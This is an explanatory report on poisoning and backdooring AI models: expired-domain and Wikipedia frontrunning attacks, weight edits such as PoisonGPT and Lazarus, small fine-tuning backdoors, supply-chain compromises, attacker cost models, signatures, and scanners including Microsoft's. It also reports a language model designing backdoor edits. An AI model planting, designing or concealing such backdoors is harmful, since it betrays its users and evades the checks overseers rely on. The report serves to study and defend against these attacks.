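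The buyer of a domain still can't change the captions, because they are part of the published list. To test whether changing the pictures alone was enough to poison a model, Carlini and colleagues looked for suitable captions in LAION-400M whose domains cost at most $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy and trained an image-and-text model on it using 16 A100 graphics cards. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted in 60% of cases. In a second test, they got the model to classify a chosen picture as unsuitable for work in more than 90% of cases.

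These results are often quoted with the $60 price, but the budget for them was up to $1,000, because the attacker needs particular captions and can't just buy the cheapest domains. The attacks also aren't backdoors, because each one causes a mistake about one chosen picture and has no trigger that the attacker could add to other pictures. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that did plant backdoors at very low poisoning rates, but in that work the attacker could also write the captions.

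### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Some of the text that language models train on comes from sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Developers download one of the complete copies that Wikipedia publishes. Volunteers typically undo vandalism within minutes, so a poisoned edit made at a random time would rarely reach a training set. But if the edit is on the page when Wikipedia makes the copy, it stays in that copy even after volunteers undo it on the live site.

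Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict when a Wikipedia article would be copied. The copying of the English Wikipedia starts on the 1st and 20th of each month, takes nearly a day, and goes through the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before its turn, a method the researchers call frontrunning. The attacker needs no domain and hardly any money. Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the words BERT, an early language model, trained on, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much broader collection of text.

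This solves the problem Graf and colleagues encountered with comments, most of which never reach the training data. The backdoor might still fail, because the attacker would need enough text to pass the developer's filters.

### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets what they had found and recommended publishing a cryptographic hash for each picture. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the code. A download program can then discard any picture whose hash doesn't match the published one. Six of the ten datasets now publish hashes as recommended, and the researchers wrote the changes that the most popular download program needed to check them. For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting before including new edits so that moderators have time to reverse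 bad ones. They notified Wikipedia but don't report that it has adopted either measure.

The fix, publishing hashes and checking them, hasn't become standard practice. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, have no hashes. Between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data was on expired domains, less than for most of the older datasets, but $1,000 would still have bought control of at least 0.01% of each. Hashes also help only if the download program checks them. Two face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, have hashes (PubFig added them in a later version), but nearly all the download programs ignored them.

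Strict checks also discard pictures that websites have resized or re-encoded for ordinary reasons, which may explain some of the reluctance to use them. Websites often make such changes. When Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M with a copy they had downloaded about five months after its release, they counted 175 million modified pictures, over 40% of the dataset. They used a model to measure how similar the pictures were, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many a hash check would reject. Even so, a hash check could remove a large share of the dataset to exclude an attacker who might control 0.01% of it.

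A hash also can't help if the poison was already on the page when the maker first collected it. This is the case with the comments that Graf and colleagues studied and with a well-timed edit to Wikipedia.

### An edited model under a borrowed name

The best-known demonstration of a weight edit outside the laboratory is Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT*, from 2023. They used ROME, a published method that changes one fact at a time, to edit GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model that BadEdit's developers also used, so that it answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI, the name of GPT-J's real developer.

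The demonstration required no special access. GPT-J was free to download, the editing code was public, and anyone can open a Hugging Face account. Huynh and Hardouin don't report what the edit cost or how long it took, but they write that it is "not that hard to do".

PoisonGPT is only loosely a backdoor. An ordinary question about the moon landing produces the false answer, so the attacker needn't add anything to the input. A topic can serve as a trigger, as a name did in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's film-review example, but PoisonGPT's edit covers one fact and produces one false answer. Making an agent run a command, as Lazarus does, is much harder.

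Huynh and Hardouin argue that benchmarks wouldn't detect such an edit. As evidence, they report that accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements, differed by only 0.1% between the original and the edited model. The edit therefore did little damage to performance on that test, but this doesn't show much about how well the false fact was hidden, since a test of toxic language is unlikely to include questions about the moon. Basic history questions might have revealed it. Their argument still holds, because an attacker can choose a fact that no benchmark includes.

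Getting people to use the model was harder than editing it. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its page, so PoisonGPT depended on users overlooking a missing letter in the name of the imitation page. Huynh and Hardouin say that this part of the attack is easy to defend against, and they don't report how many people downloaded the model by mistake. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it didn't warn them that the model gave false answers. Hugging Face disabled the page after the researchers publicly announced what they had done, so the removal isn't evidence that the site would have discovered the edit by itself.

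### Ten examples and less than $100

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, backdoored an openly published model with ten poisoned training examples. This took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, which relays a report in The Register. As a harmless test, she first taught a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when the user told it not to. She then trained a model to write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the machine using it.

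She fine-tuned the model herself, so this was attacker-run poisoned fine-tuning, though the press described it as poisoning. Her ten examples can't be compared directly with the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, because she started with a finished model and controlled its training. The nearest comparison is BadEdit's weakest baseline, in which fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on 15 examples took 200 seconds and reached a 74% attack success rate.

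Her model "reliably" produced the flawed code, but Digital Trends gives no success rate and mentions no trigger. Without a trigger, the model would write vulnerable code for everyone, including testers, so a careful buyer would be more likely to notice. Digital Trends also reports, again without figures, that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Neither Tan and colleagues nor BadEdit's developers saw such a pattern, so this result needs more support.

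The $100 is a budget, and an attack could cost less. Suppose an attacker trains an 8-billion-parameter model for ten passes over ten examples of 1,000 tokens each. At about six operations per parameter per token, this takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, or less than a minute on a machine that sustains 10¹⁴ per second. Most of the hour was probably spent on preparation and failed attempts.

Two other demonstrations used the same method with clearer triggers. *BadSeek*, described in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, needed fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one A6000 graphics card. One version added a malicious script when it wrote web pages. Another was meant to detect fraudulent emails but classified any email from the attacker's domain as safe, so the attacker could activate the backdoor simply by sending an email.

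In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher fine-tuned backdoors into five open models with different architectures, using a small adapter for each. When the models were asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, every output contained malicious code. On all the other tasks the researcher tried, the models behaved normally. Because people who work on the kernel make such requests in their ordinary work, an attacker can target this small group of valuable victims without any further action.

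These demonstrations make the computing time saved by weight edits look less important, since a fifteen-fold reduction matters little to someone who can fine-tune the model in half an hour on one graphics card. Weight edits may still be better at preserving the model's other abilities or surviving later training, but nearly all attackers could pay for the fine-tuning.

All of these attackers also face the problem that PoisonGPT had, because each produces a new file that someone must choose to use. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, flyingpenguin's reply to an essay from Paxton-Fear's employer, objects that a hostile fine-tune has a different hash from the original, so a user who insists on the original file will never load it. This is a good answer for users who download a famous model from its developer, but it helps less with the many models that other people have adapted, because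 the user wants the changed version and has no trusted hash to compare it with.

### Attacks on the software around models

Criminals have repeatedly attacked AI developers, and some of those attacks are easy to confuse with backdoored models. In security reporting, "backdoor" often means a hidden way to log in to a computer. Malicious code can also come packaged with a model, since some model files can contain code that runs when the user loads them, and some models come with a separate program. The model's weights may be ordinary in these cases.

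Malicious code runs as soon as someone installs or loads it, with that person's permissions. A backdoor in the weights does nothing until its trigger appears, and even then other software has to carry out what the model writes. Analysts can read code and recognise a known attack, but they can't spot altered weights by reading the numbers. Programs that search model hubs for malicious files usually look for code, so the number of files they find is a poor guide to how many models have backdoored weights.

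The terms get mixed up because "poisoned" and "backdoor" are also used for attacks on the software around a model. In October 2026, someone published a false version of the extension that connects Claude Code to certain code editors. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), it added the attacker's key to the user's machine so that the attacker could log in later, and it opened a connection to the attacker's server. The company behind Cursor, one of the affected editors, said the extension was available in its marketplace for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. The attacker tampered with the program around the model, not with Claude's weights, which are on Anthropic's own systems.

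In November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents, which has more than 190,000 downloads a month. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the code searched the machine it ran on for passwords and access keys, including those for Hugging Face, and sent them to the attacker. The attacker was able to publish the second version even after the package site had blocked the first.

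This case is relevant to weight edits because the attacker had obtained the right to publish under Microsoft's name. Huynh and Hardouin lacked that kind of access, so they had to misspell EleutherAI's name. A stolen Hugging Face key that allows uploads would let a thief replace a model on its developer's real page. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) similarly says that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide the write access that Lazarus requires. None of this shows that the thief used the stolen keys on models.

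Some developers publish their keys by accident. Check Point, a security company, examined about 46,500 published software packages and found 428 that contained a settings file from Claude Code. According to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, roughly one in 13 of these files held working keys for npm (a site for sharing JavaScript packages), GitHub or Hugging Face. That is about 33 files, or fewer than one in a thousand of the packages. Even fewer must hold keys that would let someone replace a model, since many of the keys belong to other services and some only allow reading. Leaked keys could be useful to an attacker who will take any victim, but they are a poor way to reach a particular model.

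Model hubs can also be broken into. In July 2026, an automated system that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into Hugging Face, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts. A break-in doesn't by itself mean that anyone altered a hosted model.

### Why so few cases come to light

None of these criminal attacks put a backdoor in a model's weights. Microsoft says it hasn't seen attackers use Lazarus. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They searched for signs of one by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC-3M, only one domain matched, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, 4.1 million domains had at least one modified picture. They examined a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most modified pictures, and found nothing that looked malicious.

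These findings are reassuring about large and obvious attacks, but their scope is narrow. Microsoft's statement is about one technique, which the company had only just made public. The search by Carlini and colleagues covered expired domains in two image datasets. It wouldn't have detected poisoned text, a brief edit to Wikipedia or an altered model.

A simple calculation shows how much a lack of confirmed cases can tell us. Suppose that N backdoored models are in circulation, that someone closely examines each of them with probability c, and that an examination finds the backdoor with probability d. If the examinations are independent, the chance that nobody finds any of them is:

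P = (1 − cd)ᴺ

Suppose investigators examine 1% of models and find half of the backdoors in those they examine. If 100 backdoored models are in circulation, there is a 61% chance that all of them go unnoticed. With 1,000, the chance is below 1%, but it rises to 61% if investigators examine only 0.1% of models. The absence of known cases is therefore decent evidence against there being many backdoored models only if investigators check a fair share of all models, and it is weak evidence against a few carefully targeted ones.

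Both c and d are probably low for models that strangers modify and upload. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, points to one large group of these, the models with "abliterated" in their names, which have been altered to stop them refusing requests. Hugging Face has over 9,000, mostly uploaded by individuals, and users have downloaded some of them millions of times. All of them are supposed to differ from the original, so finding a difference is not evidence of a backdoor.

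Large-scale checking would also produce many false alarms. The detector that Zeng and colleagues tried on Lazarus wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean models. At that rate, it would flag about 870 of 9,000 clean models, and a specialist would have to examine each one. Microsoft announced another detector in February 2026. It starts by getting the model to repeat text memorised from poisoned training data, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). An attacker who edits the weights may never have trained the model on such text, so it might have none to repeat. The detector also needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

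Investigators could miss a backdoor even after it had done harm. Language models often write insecure code even when no one has tampered with them, so a company that found a flaw like the one in Paxton-Fear's demonstration would probably treat it as an ordinary mistake. If an agent ran a harmful command, the company might suspect hidden instructions in a web page or file the agent had read. To discover the real cause, someone would have to suspect the weights and find the trigger, or compare the model with a clean copy.

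Another, more reassuring explanation is that most criminals may have no need for backdoored weights. They can already steal passwords with a malicious software package, which works immediately and doesn't depend on what a model writes. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the company Exabeam, says in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the research justifies preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". The incidents in this section fit his view, since the attackers in both software cases chose ordinary code. But security companies are good at finding attacks that use ordinary code, so the known cases would look much the same if a few attackers had chosen weights.

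## Who could do it, and at which stage

Most papers on weight edits start from an attacker who already has access. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, the attacker can write to a model's weights before its release, and the researchers don't claim that a public interface would give anyone that access. Zeng and colleagues consider two attackers for Lazarus, someone who publishes an altered copy of an open model and an employee who can change a company's weights before deployment. How serious these threats are depends mainly on how hard it is to get into such a position, and an edit that takes less work doesn't make that easier.

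### Eight kinds of attacker

Hong and colleagues describe three scenarios for their handcrafted edits. In the main one, the victim hires the attacker to train the model. Editing is of little use there because poisoned examples add almost nothing to the cost of training. In another, a middleman sells training as a service, hires an honest company to do the work and alters the model before delivering it. Editing suits the middleman better, although they could also poison the victim's data before passing it on and hope the honest company doesn't notice.

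*BackFlush* (2026) also describes another of their attackers, who uploads an altered copy of a published model. It suggests that such an attacker might edit the weights because fine-tuning a large model has an "enormous computational cost". That overstates the computation needed, since planting a backdoor takes far less training than developing a model.

The remaining scenario is an insider at a company that uses neural networks. An engineer who prepares training data can poison it but may not have permission to change the finished weights. A storage administrator can overwrite a weight file but may be unable to start a training run. A weight edit that needs few resources therefore helps the administrator much more than the engineer.

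The table separates the attackers by what they can reach.

| Attacker | Access | Stage | Feasible routes | What a cheap edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Controls some public text or pictures | Data collection | Data-only poisoning | Nothing |
| Data contractor | Writes or rates training examples | Fine-tuning | Data-only poisoning | Nothing |
| Model re-uploader | Reads an open model and publishes a copy | Publication | Poisoned fine-tuning, weight edit | May do less damage to other abilities; allows more attempts |
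| Hijacker of a publisher's account | Replaces files under a trusted name | Publication | Poisoned fine-tuning, weight edit | Little, since the attacker can prepare the file beforehand |
| Hosting provider | Holds and runs the copy that customers use | Storage and serving | Poisoned fine-tuning, weight edit | Little, since the provider has the hardware to fine-tune |
| Insider with access to stored weights | Reads and overwrites saved versions | Pretraining to storage | Weight edit; poisoned fine-tuning if they can also train | Removes the training run and shortens the time needed |
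| Conversion service | Writes a new file from someone else's model | Conversion | Either route, or a malicious choice of rounding | Adds little work to the conversion |
| Tenant on shared hardware | Runs programs on the victim's machine | Serving | Flipping bits in memory | Makes the attack more feasible by reducing the number of flips |

A web publisher's position is the easiest for an attacker to reach, but weight edits that take few resources don't help there at all. They matter most to the insider and the tenant, whose positions are much harder to reach.

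A dishonest hosting provider has simpler options than backdooring the weights. It runs the software that passes messages to and from the model, so it could use that software to change the model's answers. Altering the weights makes more sense for a single employee who controls the provider's stored files but not that software.

### Closed and open models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own systems and lets customers use the model only through a service. Outsiders can influence such a model only through its training data, for example by posting text on the web or by working as a contractor who writes examples, so the cost of editing weights is irrelevant to them. Someone who stole a copy of the weights would still need write access to the developer's systems to change the model customers use, and that access would put them in the same position as an insider.

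With an open model, anyone can read the weights, and the hard part is getting a victim to load the altered copy. Zeng and colleagues note that people who run agents on their own machines often download a quantized version, a fine-tuned version or a merge of several models instead of the original release. Each of these gives someone else a chance to supply the weights. Zeng and colleagues advise users to prefer official releases and warn that a model's popularity doesn't show that it is safe.

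The two cases overlap when a company builds a private product on an open model. An attacker who can't reach the company's systems may still be able to supply the model the company starts from. The backdoor then has to survive the company's fine-tuning. BadEdit's backdoors largely survived fine-tuning in its developers' tests.

### What the saved computing is worth

Suppose an attempt costs A for access, D for data and G for computing, and succeeds with probability p. An attacker who pays all three costs each time needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of one success is:

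C = (A + D + G) / p

Multiplying the measured times for GPT-2 XL by an assumed $2.50 per hour for one graphics card gives a G of about $5.40 for poisoned fine-tuning of the whole model and about $0.08 for BadEdit. The film reviews used in that comparison are public, so D is roughly zero for both methods. The next table assumes that each has a 10% chance of success and varies the cost of access.

| Cost of access per attempt | Fine-tuning, per success | Weight edit, per success | Saving |
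|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $54 | $0.83 | 98% |
| $10 | $154 | $101 | 35% |
| $100 | $1,054 | $1,001 | 5% |
| $1,000 | $10,054 | $10,001 | 0.5% |
| $10,000 | $100,054 | $100,001 | 0.05% |

If access costs $1,000, a 65-fold reduction in computing time lowers the total cost by half a percent. Doubling the price of the graphics card would raise the saving to only about 1%. The access costs and the 10% are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Editing halves the total cost only if access and data together cost less than about $5.

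Even this estimate overstates the saving from editing, because the formula counts the cost of computing at every attempt. An attacker can upload the same backdoored file again under another name or offer it to another victim, so they pay for computing once and for access about ten times. If access costs $1,000 each time, the saving falls from 0.5% to 0.05%.

A re-uploader can open an account on a model hub for free, as in the free row of the table, but an unknown account would probably have much less than a 10% chance of reaching a worthwhile victim. The attacker could improve those odds by building a reputation or making the model useful, but the time this takes soon costs more than $5.

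The probability of success affects the total cost far more than the price of computing does. Raising that probability from 10% to 11% lowers the total by 9%, about 17 times the saving from cheaper computing when access costs $1,000. If editing does less damage to a model's other abilities, as it did in the BadEdit comparison, users may be more likely to keep the altered copy. That could be worth more to an attacker than the saved GPU time, but no one has measured how many more people would adopt it.

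The method could also lower the probability. Li and colleagues surveyed attacks on fine-tuning and report that weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones. But Lazarus worked on recent models of up to 31 billion parameters, so this isn't true of every edit. Still, an attacker can't assume that a method from 2024 will work as well on a model released this year.

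### When low cost does help

An insider may have only a short time with the weights. If the model is public, or if the insider can take a copy home, they can prepare the altered file elsewhere, and how long that takes hardly matters. If the weights can't leave the company's systems, the insider has to compute the edit there. A two-minute edit is then much more practical than full fine-tuning, which took two hours on GPT-2 XL, or half an hour with 1,500 examples.

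Some edits also change very few weights. Liu and colleagues report one that altered 6,144 of the 1.24 billion weights in Llama-3.2-1B. At two bytes per weight, the new values take up about 12 kilobytes, compared with 2.5 gigabytes for the whole model. Someone who can write to the file only briefly, or over a slow connection, could install such an edit much more easily than a whole new model.

The amount of data matters when there is no public dataset for the victim's task. Suppose each labelled example costs 10 cents to produce. The 1,500 examples that gave poisoned fine-tuning a 97% success rate would cost $150, and BadEdit's 15 would cost $1.50. If access costs $1,000, BadEdit would save the attacker 13% of the total cost compared with poisoned fine-tuning, up from 0.5% when data is left out. The attacker would still need to know the task well enough to write the 15 examples.

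Computing time also matters more when an attacker makes repeated attempts. Backdooring 1,000 models of GPT-2 XL's size by fine-tuning would take one graphics card 90 days, whereas the measured editing time adds up to 33 hours. The gap would be smaller if each model needed its own preparatory statistics. The difference might matter to a conversion service that handles many models, or to an uploader who wants to be the first to offer a copy of each new release.

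Whether an edit works can also depend on trial and error. Liu and colleagues asked a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to edit three small open models so that they would label positive reviews as negative when a certain symbol followed the prompt. It had several hundred labelled reviews and could test each attempt on the target model.

In the first attempts, strings similar to the trigger also set off the backdoor, raising the error rate by 25 to 55 percentage points in the worst cases. The editor made an average of 3.8 candidate edits per session, and the final versions reduced that increase to less than 4 points. Over the 18 sessions, the attack succeeded an average of 99.2% of the time on the kind of review used for the edit and 97.6% on another kind.

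The same editor reached only 3.5% attack success on a smaller language model in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, where it couldn't run the target model or see any examples. The targets and triggers differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the chance to test and revise probably explains much of the improvement.

These sessions also replaced a specialist and took an average of 16.5 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The average fee of $1.74 is about 20 times the computing cost of running BadEdit on GPT-2 XL at the assumed price, but it covers the work of choosing where and how to change the weights, which could easily take a person several hours.

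This makes editing available to people who couldn't design an edit themselves. It isn't clear that editing now takes less skill than poisoned fine-tuning, which has standard tools and many tutorials. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the two.

### Memory and a 70-billion-parameter model

Training time would be a small obstacle even on a much larger model. Fine-tuning 70 billion parameters on 500,000 tokens takes:

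6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁵) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

A graphics card that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about nine minutes, which would cost less than 40 cents at the assumed price. But a single card wouldn't have enough memory to do the job this way.

Training all the weights commonly takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weight and its gradient take two bytes each, and a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages take four bytes each. For the whole model, that is about 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill 14 cards with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the intermediate results. Just running the model takes about 140 gigabytes for the weights at two bytes each, which fits on two such cards. Someone making an edit that needs only the model's internal vectors could load a few layers at a time and use even less memory.

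Memory is therefore a larger barrier than arithmetic, but an attacker can get around it by renting 16 cards for an hour, which costs $40 at the assumed price, or by using QLoRA. This form of fine-tuning stores the original weights at low precision and trains only a small set of added ones. At four bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes.

The lower precision doesn't seem to prevent a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used QLoRA to make six backdoored versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and all six reached 100% attack success on their test prompts. The memory saved by editing therefore matters mainly to someone who can't rent hardware or move the weights to it, such as an insider who has to use whatever machine the weights are stored on.

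### Controls that act before release

A developer can reduce the risk from web publishers and data contractors by filtering training data, checking contractors' work and recording where each document came from. None of these measures can reveal a change to the finished weights. Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks from different phases of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

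Hong and colleagues suggest that an outsourced trainer should supply a cryptographic proof that they carried out the agreed computation. The customer could check the proof without repeating the training. It would expose an edit made afterwards, because the delivered weights wouldn't match the result of the computation. But honest training on a poisoned dataset also gives a valid proof, so the customer would still have to trust the data. Producing such a proof for a large language model would probably cost far more than the training.

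Ordinary performance tests help little against either kind of attack. In the 18 models that Liu and colleagues edited, average scores on seven multiple-choice benchmarks changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, and scores on mathematics problems fell by at most 1.7 points on average. Liu and colleagues recommend testing strings that resemble likely triggers and counting errors in each direction separately, because opposite errors can cancel out in overall accuracy. This could expose a poorly targeted edit, but the tester has to guess roughly what the trigger looks like.

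### What hashes and signatures can establish

A hash shows only whether a file has changed, whereas a digital signature also shows who vouched for it. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard for AI models, signs the hashes of all the files in a model's folder. NVIDIA signs all the models in its own catalogue this way, according to the references in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). Signatures only help if someone checks them, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking on download is still manual. But one Red Hat product includes software that automatically checks a model before starting it.

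A signature protects well against someone who has stolen only the right to upload files, because the thief could replace the model but couldn't sign the new version. It protects less well if the thief can also log in as the publisher. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, can tie a signature to an online identity instead of a long-lived key, so a thief with the publisher's login might be able to produce a valid signature. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore also records identities and signatures in a log, which would give the real publisher a chance to notice.

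Signing a model can't reveal whether it was backdoored earlier. If an insider edits the weights and the company then signs them, the signature is valid and protects the backdoored file from further changes. The same is true of a model trained on poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues write that provenance establishes who signed a file and whether it has changed, "not whether it is safe". A re-uploader can also sign a backdoored model under their own name.

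Conversion creates a further gap, because the quantized file has a different hash from the signed original. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each transformation needs a new measurement and a new signature. The new signature shows who converted the model but doesn't prove that the conversion was faithful. If the conversion is deterministic, an independent party could repeat it and compare the hashes. Users with enough hardware could avoid the problem by converting the original themselves.

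Converting a model yourself isn't always safe either. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which the published full-precision model behaves normally and the harmful behaviour appears only when the user quantizes it. In another attack, the user's own fine-tuning activates the backdoor. The attacker prepares by simulating the victim's fine-tuning, which takes a lot of computing, and researchers have tested the method only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. In both cases the original file would have a valid signature and pass tests, so users should test the version they will run.

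The signature also has to cover the files that come with the weights. Many models come with a template, the text that software wraps around each user's message. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that can get past a check of the weights alone because people often change templates and other small files after signing. Signing all the files together and checking them when the model runs prevents that attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

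Bit-flipping attacks change a model in memory while it runs, so a signature check at loading doesn't detect them. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend further integrity checks after the model is delivered.

### Microsoft's February 2026 scanner

A scanner looks for signs of a backdoor in the model itself, so in principle it could catch changes made before signing. For the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues first give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs using different sampling settings. If the model has memorised poisoned training examples, some of these outputs should contain the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur across the outputs and scores short pieces of them as possible triggers. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts to see whether they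 change the model's behaviour.

For each candidate x, the score is an average over several prompts of:

L(x) = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

A low score makes a candidate suspicious. L_attn falls when the model attends little to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. L_ent falls when the candidate makes the output more predictable, and L_div falls when it makes the model's usual answer less likely. The other letters are fixed coefficients.

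The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned 45 of their 47 backdoored models and downloaded two that someone else had fine-tuned, so none came from a direct weight edit. They explicitly assume that the model learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. Poisoned examples made up half of each training set, or about 1,300 examples for the fixed sentence. Models that saw only 50 poisoned examples might not repeat them as readily.

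The scanner will probably do worse on edited models. An edited model may have no poisoned text to repeat, and with Lazarus one of the three signals would also be missing. Lazarus changes only the last feed-forward block, which comes after the last attention step, so the attention pattern for any given text is the same as in the original model. The other two signals should still appear, because the trigger makes the model write a fixed command. The scanner might recognise the right trigger if someone supplied it, but it is meant to find unknown triggers.

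*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) casts some doubt on the first step of Microsoft's scanner, even without an edit. The researchers drew 512 samples from a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about fiction, and only one was related to the backdoor. They didn't use the scanner's prompts and settings, so this isn't a full test of it, but the result fits Microsoft's advice to treat the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

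Bullwinkel and Severi also worked on Lazarus, but that paper's detection tests don't include the scanner. Zeng and colleagues used their own detector, which measures unusual features of the neurons in the last block, and also asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to inspect each model for up to two hours. The table lists those results alongside the scanner's.

| Method | Backdoored models tested | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
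|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed sentence | 41, all fine-tuned | 36 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Measurements of the last block | 35, all edited with Lazarus | 32 (91%) | 3 of 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 114, all edited with Lazarus | 83 (73%) | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114, all edited with Lazarus | 64 (56%) | 2 of 103 |

The language models did this without being told the attack or given the original model for comparison. Neither Astra nor Opus could replace a human check. Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 clean models, so a hub couldn't use it to approve uploads. Opus approved 96 clean models but also 47 backdoored ones.

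Another new method reads the trigger from the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. These models were also fine-tuned, so the results don't show whether the method would work on a backdoor made by editing weights directly.

Zeng and colleagues also recommend comparing an altered model with the original it supposedly came from. Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot, whereas fine-tuning and quantization usually change many weights a little. Other edits are more spread out. In 17 of Liu and colleagues' 18 sessions, the editor changed a whole matrix, and in one case it altered 22 million weights while changing the matrix's overall magnitude by only about half a percent. The change was still confined to one matrix, which would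 be unusual for ordinary full fine-tuning, so a comparison could raise suspicion, though it couldn't show what the change does.

When a model acts as an agent, its operator can also limit the damage from a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Zeng and colleagues advise keeping passwords and production systems out of the agent's reach, logging its commands, and requiring a person's approval before it does anything with serious consequences. An agent without network access can't download an attacker's script, whether the backdoor came from a web page, a contractor or an edit to the weights. These limits help less against a backdoor that only produces a wrong answer or a subtle flaw in code, because a person may approve the output without noticing the problem.
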